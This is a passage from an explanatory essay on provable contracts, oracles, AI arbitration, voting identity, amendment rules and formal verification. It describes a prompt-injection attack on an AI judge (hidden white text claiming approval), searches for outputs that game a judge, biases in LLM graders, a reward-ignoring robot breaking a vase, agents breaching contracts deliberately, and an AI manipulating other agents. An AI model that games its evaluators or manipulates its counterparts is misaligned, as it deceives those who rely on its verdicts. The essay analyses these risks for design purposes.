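50 / (0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 104.17 euros

That is a small increase. But if the contract wrongly punished honest sellers 40 per cent of the time, the deposit would have to exceed 50/0.1 = 500 euros. An honest seller would then lose more than 200 euros per sale on average, and few people would sign on those terms. When the evidence is that poor, the parties should spend money on a better inspector before asking for a larger deposit.

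## Deciding facts, disputes and amendments

Inspectors are expensive, so many contracts will need cheaper ways of finding out what happened. Suppose a restaurant's agent buys 200 kilograms of frozen fish for 2,000 euros. The escrow pays the supplier if the fish arrives by Friday and stays below −15 °C on the way. The contract's text can't establish either fact. A proof can show at most that the escrow pays only after an oracle reports both, so the parties need an oracle whose reports they are willing to treat as true.

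### Establishing a fact

They have four main options:

| Source | How it could work here | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A thermometer in the crate signs a reading every ten minutes | Somebody puts the thermometer in a freezer and leaves the fish on the dock |
| Signed statement | The driver signs a delivery note | The driver signs without looking, or takes a bribe |
| Several oracles | Three thermometers report, and the contract uses the middle reading | All three readings come from the same faulty source |
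| Claim that stands unless challenged | The supplier states that the fish arrived cold, and the restaurant has 48 hours to object | Nobody checks in time |

A valid signature doesn't make a message true. If someone puts a shipment's thermometer in a freezer, it will sign accurate readings of the freezer's air instead of the air around the goods. Sealing the thermometer into the crate, with a second sensor that records when the lid opens, makes this harder but adds to the cost of every shipment. A driver's signature is better evidence if the driver would lose a deposit or a job for signing a false statement.

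Using several oracles protects against a single bad one. If three thermometers report −18, −17 and 40 degrees because one is broken, the average is about 2 degrees but the median is −17. One faulty device out of three cannot push the median outside the range of the other two. A majority vote gives similar protection for yes-or-no questions. If each oracle is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent of the time. But if all three copy the warehouse's database, and the database is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time.

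The parties also need to consider everyone else who relies on the same oracles. Suppose each of the three oracles has staked a deposit of 3,000 euros. Corrupting two of them would cost about 6,000 euros, which is too much to spend on cheating over 2,000 euros' worth of fish. But if the same readings decide fifty such sales, the sales total 100,000 euros and the bribe becomes worthwhile.

Letting a claim stand unless someone challenges it is usually the cheapest option, because most deliveries go well and need no investigation. The restaurant has a good reason to check, since it loses 2,000 euros if a false claim stands. Outsiders have less reason. If checking a claim costs an outsider 2 euros and exposing a false one earns 100, checking pays only when more than 2 per cent of claims are false, so rewards for outsiders can't be expected to push the rate of false claims much below that level.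 A sensible approach is to let the supplier's claim stand and consult the three thermometers only if the restaurant objects.

AI has made false evidence much easier to produce, so a photograph of the fish on the restaurant's counter is weaker evidence than it used to be. An oracle is harder to fool if it can choose what to look at. A robot with a camera could open a crate at random, read the label and compare it with the delivery note. Faking a warehouse that looks consistent wherever the camera turns is much harder than faking one photograph. The expense of a robot wouldn't be justified for a crate of fish, but it might be for a shipment of computer chips worth 20 million euros.

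### Judging whether work is good enough

Suppose a firm will pay 400 euros for the translation of a manual if the translation is adequate. For questions like this, Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties appoint an expert, a procedure they fix at signing, such as a named model with an agreed prompt. The expert's verdict counts as true under the contract. If the expert accepts the translation, the translator's agent can prove this and collect the money.

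The Airlock records the first verdict, as it did with the hotel rating. Otherwise, an agent could keep asking until it got the verdict it wanted. If the model passes a particular bad translation 20 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. But the rule applies only to the same evidence, and moving a few commas in a translation arguably produces new evidence, so the contract should also limit the number of submissions. With three submissions, the chance of a pass is still 49 per cent. If the model judges each submission five times and the majority decides, the chance falls to about 16 per cent.

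Repetition removes only random errors, and researchers who use language models to grade answers have found consistent biases. Verdicts can depend on which of two answers comes first, and models often rate longer answers higher. When a dispute has two sides, the contract can run the model with the sides in both orders and send the case to a person if the verdict changes.

The choice of model can decide a dispute before anyone presents evidence. When Vernie and Grabmair had language models formalise EU law, eight models split evenly on the meaning of one clause of the AI Act. A party that knew how each model interpreted a disputed term could propose the one that favoured it, and the other party might see nothing wrong with the choice. Both parties should test the proposed model on a few borderline cases before they sign.

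The translator can also attack the expert directly. They might add a line of white text to the file saying that a senior reviewer has already approved the work. The Airlock doesn't protect against this, because its proofs take the verdict as given. The translator could also get a copy of the model, privately test thousands of versions of a bad translation, and submit one that passes, so that the recorded verdicts would show only a single successful attempt.

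A secret prompt would make this harder, but then the translator could not check that the prompt was fair. The parties would do better to agree on a list of several models, draw one at random after the translator submits the work, and have a person review a sample of the verdicts. The list also helps if a company withdraws one of its models before the contract ends. Models that anyone can download and run don't have that problem, but they are the easiest to practise on.

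### Disputes about meaning

A deeper objection to all these methods is that many disputes concern the meaning of what happened, which no sensor can record. Suppose a contractor promised to make "reasonable efforts" to repair a website within a day, and the logs show two emails and a failed restart. Both sides may accept the logs and still disagree about whether those efforts were reasonable. If an AI system monitors the contract, its interpretation may enter the record as though it were a measurement. A party that can write plausible explanations in the expected format may get the interpretation it wants.

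One reply is that a capable system can infer a lot from visible facts, and that monitoring is most useful for agreements about things people can observe. That is a good reason to write "restart the server within 30 minutes" instead of "reasonable efforts" wherever the parties can. But this doesn't answer the objection fully, because the parties often can't list in advance everything a reasonable contractor would do. For these terms, the expert makes a decision that the parties have agreed to accept. The record should read "the expert judged the efforts reasonable" and include the evidence, so that a later reviewer knows it was a judgement.

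Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI arbitration could handle such disputes. The system would explain its reading of the contract at the start, and the parties would confirm that reading. In a dispute, it would collect documents and messages, interview both sides, simulate a debate between reasonable points of view, and publish its reasoning with the decision. It could then release money from escrow automatically. For a small fee, either side could have an automated system reconsider the case in more depth. A larger fee would bring in human auditors, and the parties could ultimately go to court.

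The size of the appeal fee determines which cases people appeal. Suppose the loser of a 400-euro dispute can pay 100 euros for a human review and gets the fee back on winning. If q is the chance of winning, an appeal is worthwhile when 400q > 100(1 − q), or when q is above 20 per cent. With a fee of 400 euros, q would have to be above 50 per cent. Raising the fee therefore saves reviewers' time but leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

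Forethought thinks that language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps, but may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases. They also can't handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and nobody can yet verify that a system is fully neutral. Disputes about purely digital work are a good place to start because they avoid some of the problems with evidence. An arbitration firm could also run an AI system alongside its human arbitrators for a year, without acting on the AI's verdicts, and compare the results. Until somebody has done this for a given type of dispute, the parties should probably use AI verdicts only for amounts they can afford to lose.

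### Counting people instead of accounts

Fees and deposits deter a dishonest trader less if the trader can come back under a new name. Voting rules depend on identity even more. In quadratic voting, v votes on a question take v² credits, so 100 credits buy 10 votes. If one person splits the 100 credits among four false identities, each has 25 credits and buys 5 votes, for a total of 20. In general, n identities sharing c credits can buy

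n × √(c/n) = √(nc)

votes, so a hundred identities would turn 10 votes into 100. It is worse if the organisers give every registered voter 100 credits, because four identities then have 400 credits and 40 votes.

The square-root rule is not alone in rewarding people who split their credits across several accounts. Splitting gains votes whenever 100 credits buy less than four times as many votes as 25 credits. Limiting the influence of large holders in this way therefore requires checking who is behind each account. One vote per euro needs no such check, but it lets the richest participants decide.

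A proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. Organisers can get this evidence in several ways:

- Checking identity documents works only for people who have them, and a government can issue false ones.
- Scanning irises or other body features makes duplicates hard to create, but people have to trust the device and whoever stores the data.
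- Having existing members vouch for new ones is cheap, but a group can vouch for people it has invented.
- Holding meetings everywhere at the same hour prevents anyone from attending two, but many people won't come.

None of these requires voters to reveal their names each time they vote. A person can receive a credential containing a secret number. For each ballot, they publish a hash of that number and the ballot's title. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the hash comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. If someone votes twice in the same ballot, the same hash appears twice and the contract counts only one vote. Each ballot's title produces a different hash, so nobody can link a person's votes across ballots.

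This also keeps a person from gaining extra votes by running many agents. If Kim's fifty agents all vote using her credential, they all produce the same hash, so they share one vote.

But a credential can't show that its owner made the decision. Kim could pay 49 strangers to let her agents vote with their credentials. A secret ballot would not prevent this, because her own agents would cast the votes. One owner can also register many companies. A marketplace could count those companies as one member if it can find out who owns them.

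Real people can also gain by trading votes. Suppose Kim cares only about one question and Lars only about another, and each has 100 credits. If they vote separately, each gets 10 votes on their own question. If each spends 50 credits on each question instead, their combined total is 2 × √50, or about 14 votes per question. No identity check can prevent this, and AI agents would make partners for such trades much easier to find.

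### Rules for changing the rules

A provable meta-contract can specify how members amend a contract. For a marketplace of thirty firms, it might read:

```
Proposer:        any firm that has been a member for 90 days.
Submission:      the new rules, the code that makes the change, and a proof
                 that both respect the protected clauses.
Voters:          firms that were members when the proposal appeared, one vote each.
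Majority:        two thirds of all those firms, within 14 days.
Delay:           the change takes effect 30 days after the vote.
Existing deals:  these finish under the rules that the parties signed.
Protected:       1. No change may take a member's money, except as
                    a deal that the member has signed provides.
                 2. Any member may withdraw and leave during the delay.
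                 3. No change may alter this list or the need for a proof.
```

A change needs the votes of 20 firms, two thirds of the total. If the rule counted only the votes cast and three firms voted, two could change the contract for everyone.

The first set of rules must respect the protected clauses, and every later set comes with a proof that it does too. By induction, every version respects them, however many times the members amend the contract. This argument needs the third protected clause, because without it a majority could delete the first clause from the list in one vote and take a member's money in the next.

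Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project on Ethereum, shows what can happen with weaker rules. Members had votes in proportion to their holdings (Schneier 2022, *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft*). According to Halborn's *Explained*, an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect 24 hours after its submission. An attacker proposed a transfer of the project's assets, waited a day and took out a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* puts the loan at 1.04 billion dollars, enough to give the attacker a brief supermajority. The attacker passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reports a loss of about 182 million dollars on 17 April 2022, of which the attacker kept about 76 million.

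Suppose members have deposited 30 million euros in a fund, and each euro carries one vote. An attacker who borrows 60 million and deposits it has 60 of the 90 million votes, or two thirds. The attacker votes to take all 90 million, repays the 60 million and keeps 30 million, less a fee. The lender runs almost no risk, because the transaction is cancelled if the borrower can't repay.

Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the vote. rekt.news' *Beanstalk* blames the attack on flash loans combined with the lack of any delay before a successful proposal took effect. Members had little reason to leave during the 24 hours, because the proposal had no visible support, and they had no time to leave after the vote. A proof that the program followed its amendment rule would not have helped either, since the attack depended on the program following that rule.

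Under the marketplace's rule, the borrowed votes would not count because the borrower was not a member when the proposal appeared. Even if the attacker won the vote, the other firms would have 30 days to withdraw their money. The first protected clause would also block the proposal for lack of a valid proof. The proof must cover the code that makes the change as well as the new rules. Blockworks notes that a Beanstalk upgrade could run any code, so an upgrade could empty the fund and still leave reasonable rules in place.

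Because of delays, the marketplace may need 44 days to fix a serious bug, during which attackers can learn about it from the proposal. The members could give a small committee the power to pause all deals once for up to seven days, with no power to move money. The camera escrow, which always paid out by the end of day 30, would then pay out by the end of day 37. If the committee could pause deals repeatedly, nobody could prove that the escrow would ever pay.

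Protecting a clause forever can also be a mistake. If a member firm goes bankrupt and nobody can sign for it, the first clause may trap its money, even though a court has decided who should receive it. Allowing members to change protected clauses by unanimous vote wouldn't solve this, because the bankrupt firm can't vote, so the contract needs a way to recognise a court's decision.

### Contracts that AI agents make

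U.S. law already allows computers to make contracts without human review. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law, covers what it calls electronic agents. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted it, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception. The federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code also apply. Under the Massachusetts version of the model law, set out in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

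The UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. It becomes law only where a state enacts it. Under its main provisions:

- A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed how an automated system formed it.
- The same applies to a contract whose terms are computer code, or whose terms use a data source that keeps changing. This would cover a provable contract with an oracle.
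- The parties can agree on whose action an automated action is. Otherwise it belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

The word "solely" matters because a contract can still be void for fraud or an illegal purpose, even if a program carried it out correctly.

The Model Law also covers unexpected actions by an agent. Suppose a seller's agent misreads a price list and offers laptops worth 900 euros for 9 euros. The offer still counts as the seller's, but the buyer can't rely on it if the seller could not reasonably have expected such an offer and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the seller did not expect it. The buyer should probably have known at 9 euros, but a sale at 850 euros would almost certainly stand. The parties can agree on a different rule, so two firms that want every accepted offer to be final can say so in their contract.

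Businesses can settle other questions by agreement. The European Law Institute has drafted the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which firms can adopt without waiting for their legislature to act.

### Stopping and undoing a contract

The EU has gone further and required an off switch, but only in smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, which Article 36 of its Data Act covers. Bundesnetzagentur's *smart contract*, a summary by the German regulator, lists the requirements as protection against errors and manipulation, safe ways to interrupt and terminate transactions, archiving, and access control. These apply to vendors but not to firms that develop smart contracts purely for their own use. Article 36 would not cover Ada and Ben's escrow, but it might well cover a vendor's smart contract that an AI agent used to buy a firm's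 sensor data.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, supports the deletion on the grounds that key terms such as "robustness" are unclear and that a termination mechanism may be incompatible with blockchains with unchangeable records. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) would keep the article because deleting it would remove important minimum safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the Council's agreed position on the wider package on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start once Parliament has its own position. Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* reports that the responsible committees aim to vote before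 February 2027. Article 36 remains law until the two sides agree.

Even Article 36 doesn't give courts a way to stop the program directly. The act's preamble, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, treats termination as something both parties consent to, and leaves ordinary contract and consumer law unchanged. If one party wants to stop the program and the other refuses, the first still has to go to court.

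The program may already have paid by the time the court rules. The court can order the recipient to return the money, which works if somebody can identify the recipient and the recipient has assets. Beanstalk's attacker was anonymous. Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, reports that the project offered the attacker a bounty for returning 90 per cent of the money. If a contract holds payments for a week, the victim has some time to get a court order, but every honest seller also waits a week.

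Alternatively, the parties can build court orders into the specification:

```
If two of three named keyholders sign an order from the agreed court,
the contract publishes the order and waits 72 hours.
It then pays the money still in escrow to whomever the order names,
unless two keyholders have withdrawn their signatures.
```

The three keyholders could be a court officer, a notary and an arbitration body. The wait gives the parties time to expose a forged order. The theorem that money leaves the escrow only under the terms of the deal becomes weaker, because it must now include the exception "or under a published order". Some users will dislike this arrangement, since two corrupt keyholders could take the money and a government might pressure the keyholders. Courts in two countries may also issue conflicting orders, and the contract can recognise only one of them.

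The parties remain subject to the law even if they leave the clause out. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, a party that breaks a legal rule generally can't escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system. A firm would have a poor excuse for breaking a court order if it had launched a payment program it could not stop and the program kept paying. For small purchases, a later refund is probably enough. For an escrow that holds millions, the exception seems to justify accepting the weaker theorem, provided the parties choose the court and the keyholders before they deposit any money.

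## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A court can ask what the parties to a contract meant, but a program only carries out what they wrote. The parties therefore need to compare the formal text with their intentions before they deposit any money. They can't prove that the two match, because a proof needs two formal texts and an intention isn't one. Often the parties have no intention about a particular situation, because nobody had thought about it.

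Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping them to make sure that nothing is missing. Some fairly ordinary methods can help too. Suppose a marketplace wants to formalise a clause that its sellers have used for years: "deliver in good condition within a reasonable time". A first version might be:

```
The seller has performed if
  the courier records a delivery within 10 days of payment, and
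  the inspector reports no damage.
```

It would be easy to prove that a program applies this rule correctly, but harder to find out whether the rule is the right one.

### Four checks on one clause

The marketplace can start by applying the rule to past sales. Suppose it has records of 200 sales in which the parties or an arbitrator settled whether the seller had performed, and the rule's result differs from theirs in 14. In nine of these, pianos and wardrobes took two or three weeks to arrive, which the buyers had accepted because heavy goods need a specialist carrier. In three, flowers arrived fresh on day 6 but too late for an event the buyer had mentioned. In the other two, second-hand lamps had scratches that the seller had disclosed in the listing. So the time limit has to depend on the goods, and "no damage" has to allow for disclosed faults.

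A rule with enough exceptions can fit any set of old cases, so the drafters should keep some back, say 50, and test the revised rule on those. The old cases will still leave out rare situations. If something happens in one sale out of 500, the chance that it appears nowhere in 200 records is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. Records of human sales are also a weak guide to how AI sellers will behave, because few people would study a contract for an hour to gain 2 euros, but an agent might do it on every sale.

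The drafters can therefore search for outcomes that satisfy the text but that no party would accept. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the Python testing library Hypothesis, describes one way to do this, called property-based testing. The user states a property that should always be true, and the software generates random cases to look for one where it is false. Here the property could be that any seller who has performed under the rule has given the buyer the listed item. The search would soon find an undamaged parcel with the wrong item inside, which satisfies the rule but not the property.

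Random tests often miss errors at exact boundaries. If delivery times are recorded in minutes and run to 20 days, there are 28,800 possible values, and 1,000 random tests have only about a 3 per cent chance of including the exact minute of the deadline. A solver can find that minute directly. But neither method can find a problem that involves facts missing from the model. If the model has no address, neither will produce a case where the courier leaves the parcel at the wrong house. To find such cases, the marketplace could pay people or AI agents to play a dishonest seller who wants to satisfy the text as cheaply as possible. Somebody also has to recognise a bad outcome when it appears, because the auction that gave away its goods satisfied all its theorems, and only a person who cared about income would have objected.

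The third method takes the comparison of two translations, as in the computing hire, a step further. Two teams formalise the clause independently and then try to prove that their versions agree on every case:

```
theorem same_rule (c : Case) : teamA c ↔ teamB c
```

Suppose team A's version of the clause checks the condition of the goods when the seller hands them to the courier, and team B's checks it when they reach the buyer. The two versions can't be proved equivalent, because if a vase leaves the shop intact on day 2 and breaks in the van on day 3, the seller has performed under A's version but not under B's. The original clause doesn't settle who bears the risk of transport, and the parties may never have discussed it.

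A successful proof covers every case that the teams' shared list of facts can describe, but both teams will overlook anything missing from the list, such as a strike. Shared mistakes also go unnoticed, as in the comparisons of EU law. If both teams treat "a reasonable time" as 10 days, the proof shows only that they picked the same number. Two copies of one language model are especially likely to share mistakes.

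Finally, somebody who has not seen the original clause can restate the formal text to the parties in plain words. Someone who has seen the clause may just repeat "within a reasonable time", and everyone will agree to it. Someone working only from the formal text would have to write "within 10 days, even if a strike stops all deliveries". Specific cases are better still: "You paid for a lamp on 1 March. A strike stopped every courier until the 12th, and the lamp arrived on the 13th. The seller has broken the contract." If the buyer thinks this is fair and the seller doesn't, the two never shared an intention for the specification to match.

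People often approve texts they haven't read, so it would help to ask them to predict what the specification would do in ten cases before showing them the answers. Wrong predictions would reveal misunderstandings that a signature doesn't show. The plain-language version can also mistranslate the specification.

After these checks, the rule might read:

```
The seller has performed if the goods
  reach the buyer's address within the limit for their category
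    (5 days for fresh goods, 10 for most others, 21 for heavy ones),
    not counting days when no courier serves the route, and
  match the listing on arrival, apart from faults that it disclosed.
If either party claims that this result is unreasonable, the named expert decides.
```

Most of this rule is precise, but the last line uses the vague word again. The drafters could replace it with more rules, such as ones about events a buyer has mentioned, but they would then have to define "mentioned".

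### Why parties leave gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Its example is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The parties probably don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, so the promise is less complete than it looks.

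Some gaps in a contract are oversights, and others are not worth the effort of filling. The parties may also leave out a fact that no court could verify, such as how carefully the seller packed a vase. Sometimes they expect to know more later, so they plan to renegotiate or to let a court decide. Sometimes one side keeps quiet on purpose. A seller who has heard that couriers may strike has a reason not to suggest a clause about strikes, because the buyer would then ask for a lower price.

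A contract can even work better if it leaves out something that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Milgrom on teachers. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a bonus for each day that a parcel arrives early could lead sellers to rush the packing.

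Someone still has to decide what happens in cases the contract doesn't cover. A standard result in this literature is that this authority, and the resulting profit or loss, should go to the party whose choices left out of the contract most affect the joint gain. This suggests that the seller should pay for the vase that broke in the van, since the seller chose the packing and the courier.

Courts and social norms fill many of the remaining gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't include vases. A person working on the same terms would walk round the vase. Her contract has an implied term against breaking things, and if she ignored it she might have to pay damages, lose future work or feel ashamed. People can sensibly sign incomplete contracts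 because both sides expect a neutral process to fill the gaps in a way they can roughly predict.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI agents will need a similar ability to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful, and to count those judgements against the actions. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the setting. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, breaking the vase may be fine, unless the patients consider the vase sacred.

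Current language models can probably predict such judgements much more easily than the systems of 2018 could. But an agent that predicts a judgement may still not give it weight, as the deliberate breaches in the catering games showed. An Airlock checks only the written constraint, so a provable contract has no implied terms unless the parties give an expert or a court the power to apply them.

### Whether cheap drafting would fill the gaps

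If cost is one reason for gaps, AI that drafts clauses for almost nothing might seem to remove it. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, argues that the effect could go either way, because AI also makes disputes cheaper. A simple version of the argument uses three numbers. Let p be the chance that a situation arises, L the cost of the dispute it would cause, and c the cost of writing a clause to prevent that dispute. The clause is worth writing if

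pL > c

If a dispute costs 2,000 euros and a clause costs 50, the parties should write a clause for any situation with a probability above 2.5 per cent. If AI cuts the cost of a clause to 5 euros, the threshold falls to 0.25 per cent and the contract gets longer. But if AI also cuts the cost of a dispute to 200 euros, the threshold goes back to 2.5 per cent.

Thompson expects contracts to become more complete in areas such as large construction projects, where nearly every delay is expensive, and possibly less complete for mass-produced consumer goods. He also doubts that a tool for producing text will reduce the cost of verifying what happened or enforcing the result by much.

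Even very cheap drafting may leave contracts coarse. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, separate the costs of writing a contract from the costs of producing evidence later. Suppose a contract grades the condition of goods from 0 to 1 and sets one price for each band of grades. Splitting a band of width t brings a gain of roughly at³, where a is a constant, because it makes a small improvement in a narrow range of cases. The cost is roughly bt², because the drafters have to distinguish every grade in one half from every grade in the other. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if

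t > b/a

If AI cuts b by 90 per cent, the narrowest worthwhile band becomes a tenth as wide, but the number of bands stays finite as long as drafting costs anything. In the model, evidence costs alone don't keep the number finite, however high they are, because the principal pays only for evidence about what actually happens. The number of bands also need not grow with the amount at stake, which may help explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "best efforts".

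*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) applies this model to AI agents. Rinehart thinks cheaper drafting should make contracts more complete, but he warns that courts may not accept an agent's logs as proof of a breach, and that US state laws forbid anyone but a lawyer to draft legal documents for others. He suspects that a court would throw out a contract drafted by two agents. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary purchases, since US law already recognises contracts that electronic agents form without human review. His worry about evidence is more serious. The model assumes that the parties can get evidence at some finite cost, but there is no record of what they would have thought reasonable in a situation they never considered.

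Long contracts also need more checking. Suppose each clause an AI system writes has a 0.1 per cent chance of differing from what the parties meant. A contract with 20 clauses would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one such error, and a contract with 1,000 clauses would have about a 63 per cent chance. AI will probably make contracts more detailed where facts are easy to measure, such as delivery times, and keep words like "reasonable" elsewhere.

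### The dispute over the whole programme

In an online discussion in August 2024, Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++, asked Omohundro whether he expected to formalise social systems. Omohundro suggested starting with mechanisms such as quadratic voting. Dai did not expect social systems to be formalised, and he thought philosophers were making progress too slowly to solve the problem in time.

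Dai quoted his own 2012 post, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, which asks what it means to have secure property rights. Suppose someone lives in an impregnable fortress, but an AI system uses a false argument to persuade them to give up their goals and serve its goals instead. They still own the fortress, but it isn't clear that their rights are secure. The same could happen with the delivery clause. If a seller's agent talks the buyer's agent into confirming that a broken lamp is in good condition, the contract records a valid confirmation. To forbid this, the drafters would have to define the difference between persuading an agent and subverting it. Dai doubts that anyone can do this without referring to the agent's goals.

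He also drew on his experience with cryptography, where researchers have often proved a system secure and then found that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. They were still making these mistakes after decades of work. Ada and Ben's first specification had the second kind of mistake, because it allowed the escrow to keep their property for ever.

Omohundro replied that AI attacks on banking, voting and communications are likely to be too fast and numerous for people to handle. Automated defences will need rules, he argued, and attackers will exploit any rules that nobody has made precise and proved robust. Formalising simple mechanisms first fits his earlier advice in Self-Aware Systems' *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) to begin with tightly constrained AI systems that run only on specified hardware and within their allotted resources. He accepted then that safety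 would be harder to specify for systems that engage with the world, and left that for later.

Dai thought this made the plan more feasible but left out many dangers, including biological weapons designed with AI, so it could not replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro answered that the modest aims were only for the first stage, and that he would welcome a pause if one were possible. His order of work seems right for auctions and votes, where people can already state many of the rules exactly. But the threat of attack makes good definitions more valuable without making manipulation easier to define, and Dai's question about manipulation remains unanswered.

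Nick Szabo, whose views the 2012 post criticised, gave a different reason for caution in his reply. He pointed out that millions of people had developed the law over more than a thousand years and tested it on people with very different values. A newly written specification has not been tested this way, which is a good argument for letting courts and experts correct it.

Andrew Dickson's critique, also from 2024, is mainly about the physical world. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules that a prover could use. Even with such rules, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to check its software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20 per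 cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular physical machine matches the one in the proof, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everyday phenomena, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. He added that nobody has to verify every possible system, because people can design new ones to be easy to verify. This is a good answer for a lock or an escrow program, but it is less helpful for predicting whether a particular vase will survive a journey in a van, even if the laws of physics are complete.

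Another participant pointed out that even in software, a program can carry a proof that it behaves as specified, but it is much harder to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model of the world is accurate enough.

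Part of the disagreement is about how much the proofs are supposed to cover. One defender complained that Dickson had attacked the idea of proving any DNA sequence harmless, when some proposals were narrower, such as a synthesiser that can't make certain listed pathogens.

### What a missing proof means

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from Gödel's completeness theorem would answer much of Dickson's critique if it applied directly to the world. Omohundro repeated it in his reply, claiming that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. Let T be a set of axioms that describes the system and let S be the safety property. What the theorem implies is:

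If T does not prove S, then S is false in at least one model of T.

A "model" here is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, even if it describes something that can't happen in the real system. Suppose the axioms for the delivery clause say that the seller hands over the goods within 5 days and that the courier delivers them some time later. These axioms don't prove that the goods arrive within 10 days, because they allow a courier to take 40 days. But if every real courier takes at most 3 days, goods handed over on time will arrive within 10 days, and the proof fails only because the axioms omit the courier's 3-day limit.

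Adding the axiom that couriers take at most 4 days makes the proof easy, since 5 + 4 = 9. If a strike delays a parcel until day 15, the goods are late even though the proof is still valid. A proof from the axioms is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a property to hold in the world.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. This supports their argument in the case of a closed machine whose axioms describe every state and step exactly. A program could in principle check every state the machine can reach, and would end with either a proof or a violation, as with the nine combinations in Ada and Ben's sale. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will find a proof unless it has a shorter form than a check of every state. A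 marketplace is also not a closed machine, because people and couriers keep doing things that its axioms may not describe.

For a program with unlimited memory, the argument can fail even if the axioms describe the program perfectly. Suppose an escrow checks every possible proof in ordinary arithmetic and pays a thief if it finds a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, the thief never gets paid. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the escrow safe. The thief gets paid in some models of the axioms, but only after a number of steps larger than every ordinary whole number, which no real program could complete.

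A failed proof is still useful to people checking a contract. A solver can give them a counterexample, such as a courier who takes 40 days, and they can ask whether that could really happen. If it could, the contract needs a clause for it. If they think it couldn't, they can add a 4-day limit as an assumption and agree who pays if the assumption is wrong.
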